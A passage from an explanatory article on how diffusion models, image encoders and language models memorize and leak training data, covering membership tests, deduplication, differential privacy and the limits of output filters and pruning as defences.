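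Longer training also increased leakage from the diffusion models. As their image quality improved, the share of training images identified by a membership test with a 1% false-positive rate rose from 7% to nearly all. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues therefore worry that better diffusion models will be less private. The link between quality and leakage is weaker for encoders, since BYOL had high accuracy and the lowest déjà vu score.

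### Which defences carry over

A company can scan a language model's output for protected text and block any match, or train the model to refuse requests for it. Ahmed and colleagues' results show that these measures can fail, and users can remove an output filter from a model whose weights are public. An encoder outputs a vector, which has no words or pixels for a filter to match. The nearest equivalent defense is to return less information, for example by withholding the projector's output or the separate vectors for each image patch.

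Deduplication helps protect both kinds of model but is not sufficient on its own. In the tests by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, Pythia models trained on deduplicated data leaked no less than the ordinary versions. For the models with 1.4 billion parameters, 0.58% of the output was memorized in the deduplicated version, compared with 0.45% in the ordinary one. A likely reason is that the deduplicated dataset was smaller but the developers trained both versions on the same number of tokens, so the model saw the remaining documents more often. An encoder's developer could make the same mistake by removing duplicates and then adding epochs to keep the training time constant.

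Differential privacy also applies to encoders in principle, because its guarantee doesn't depend on what the model outputs. It is harder to apply to an encoder trained with a contrastive loss than to an ordinary language model, because each example's contrastive loss depends on the other examples in the batch. Nobody has yet published an encoder that, like VaultGemma, has a strict guarantee covering a web-scale training set.

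The pruning results suggest that a method meant to remove memorized data from an encoder might only block the usual way of extracting it, even if the method preserved the encoder's accuracy. If background crops no longer revealed the objects in the full images, a developer would still need to test other crops, other layers and inputs optimised against the altered model.
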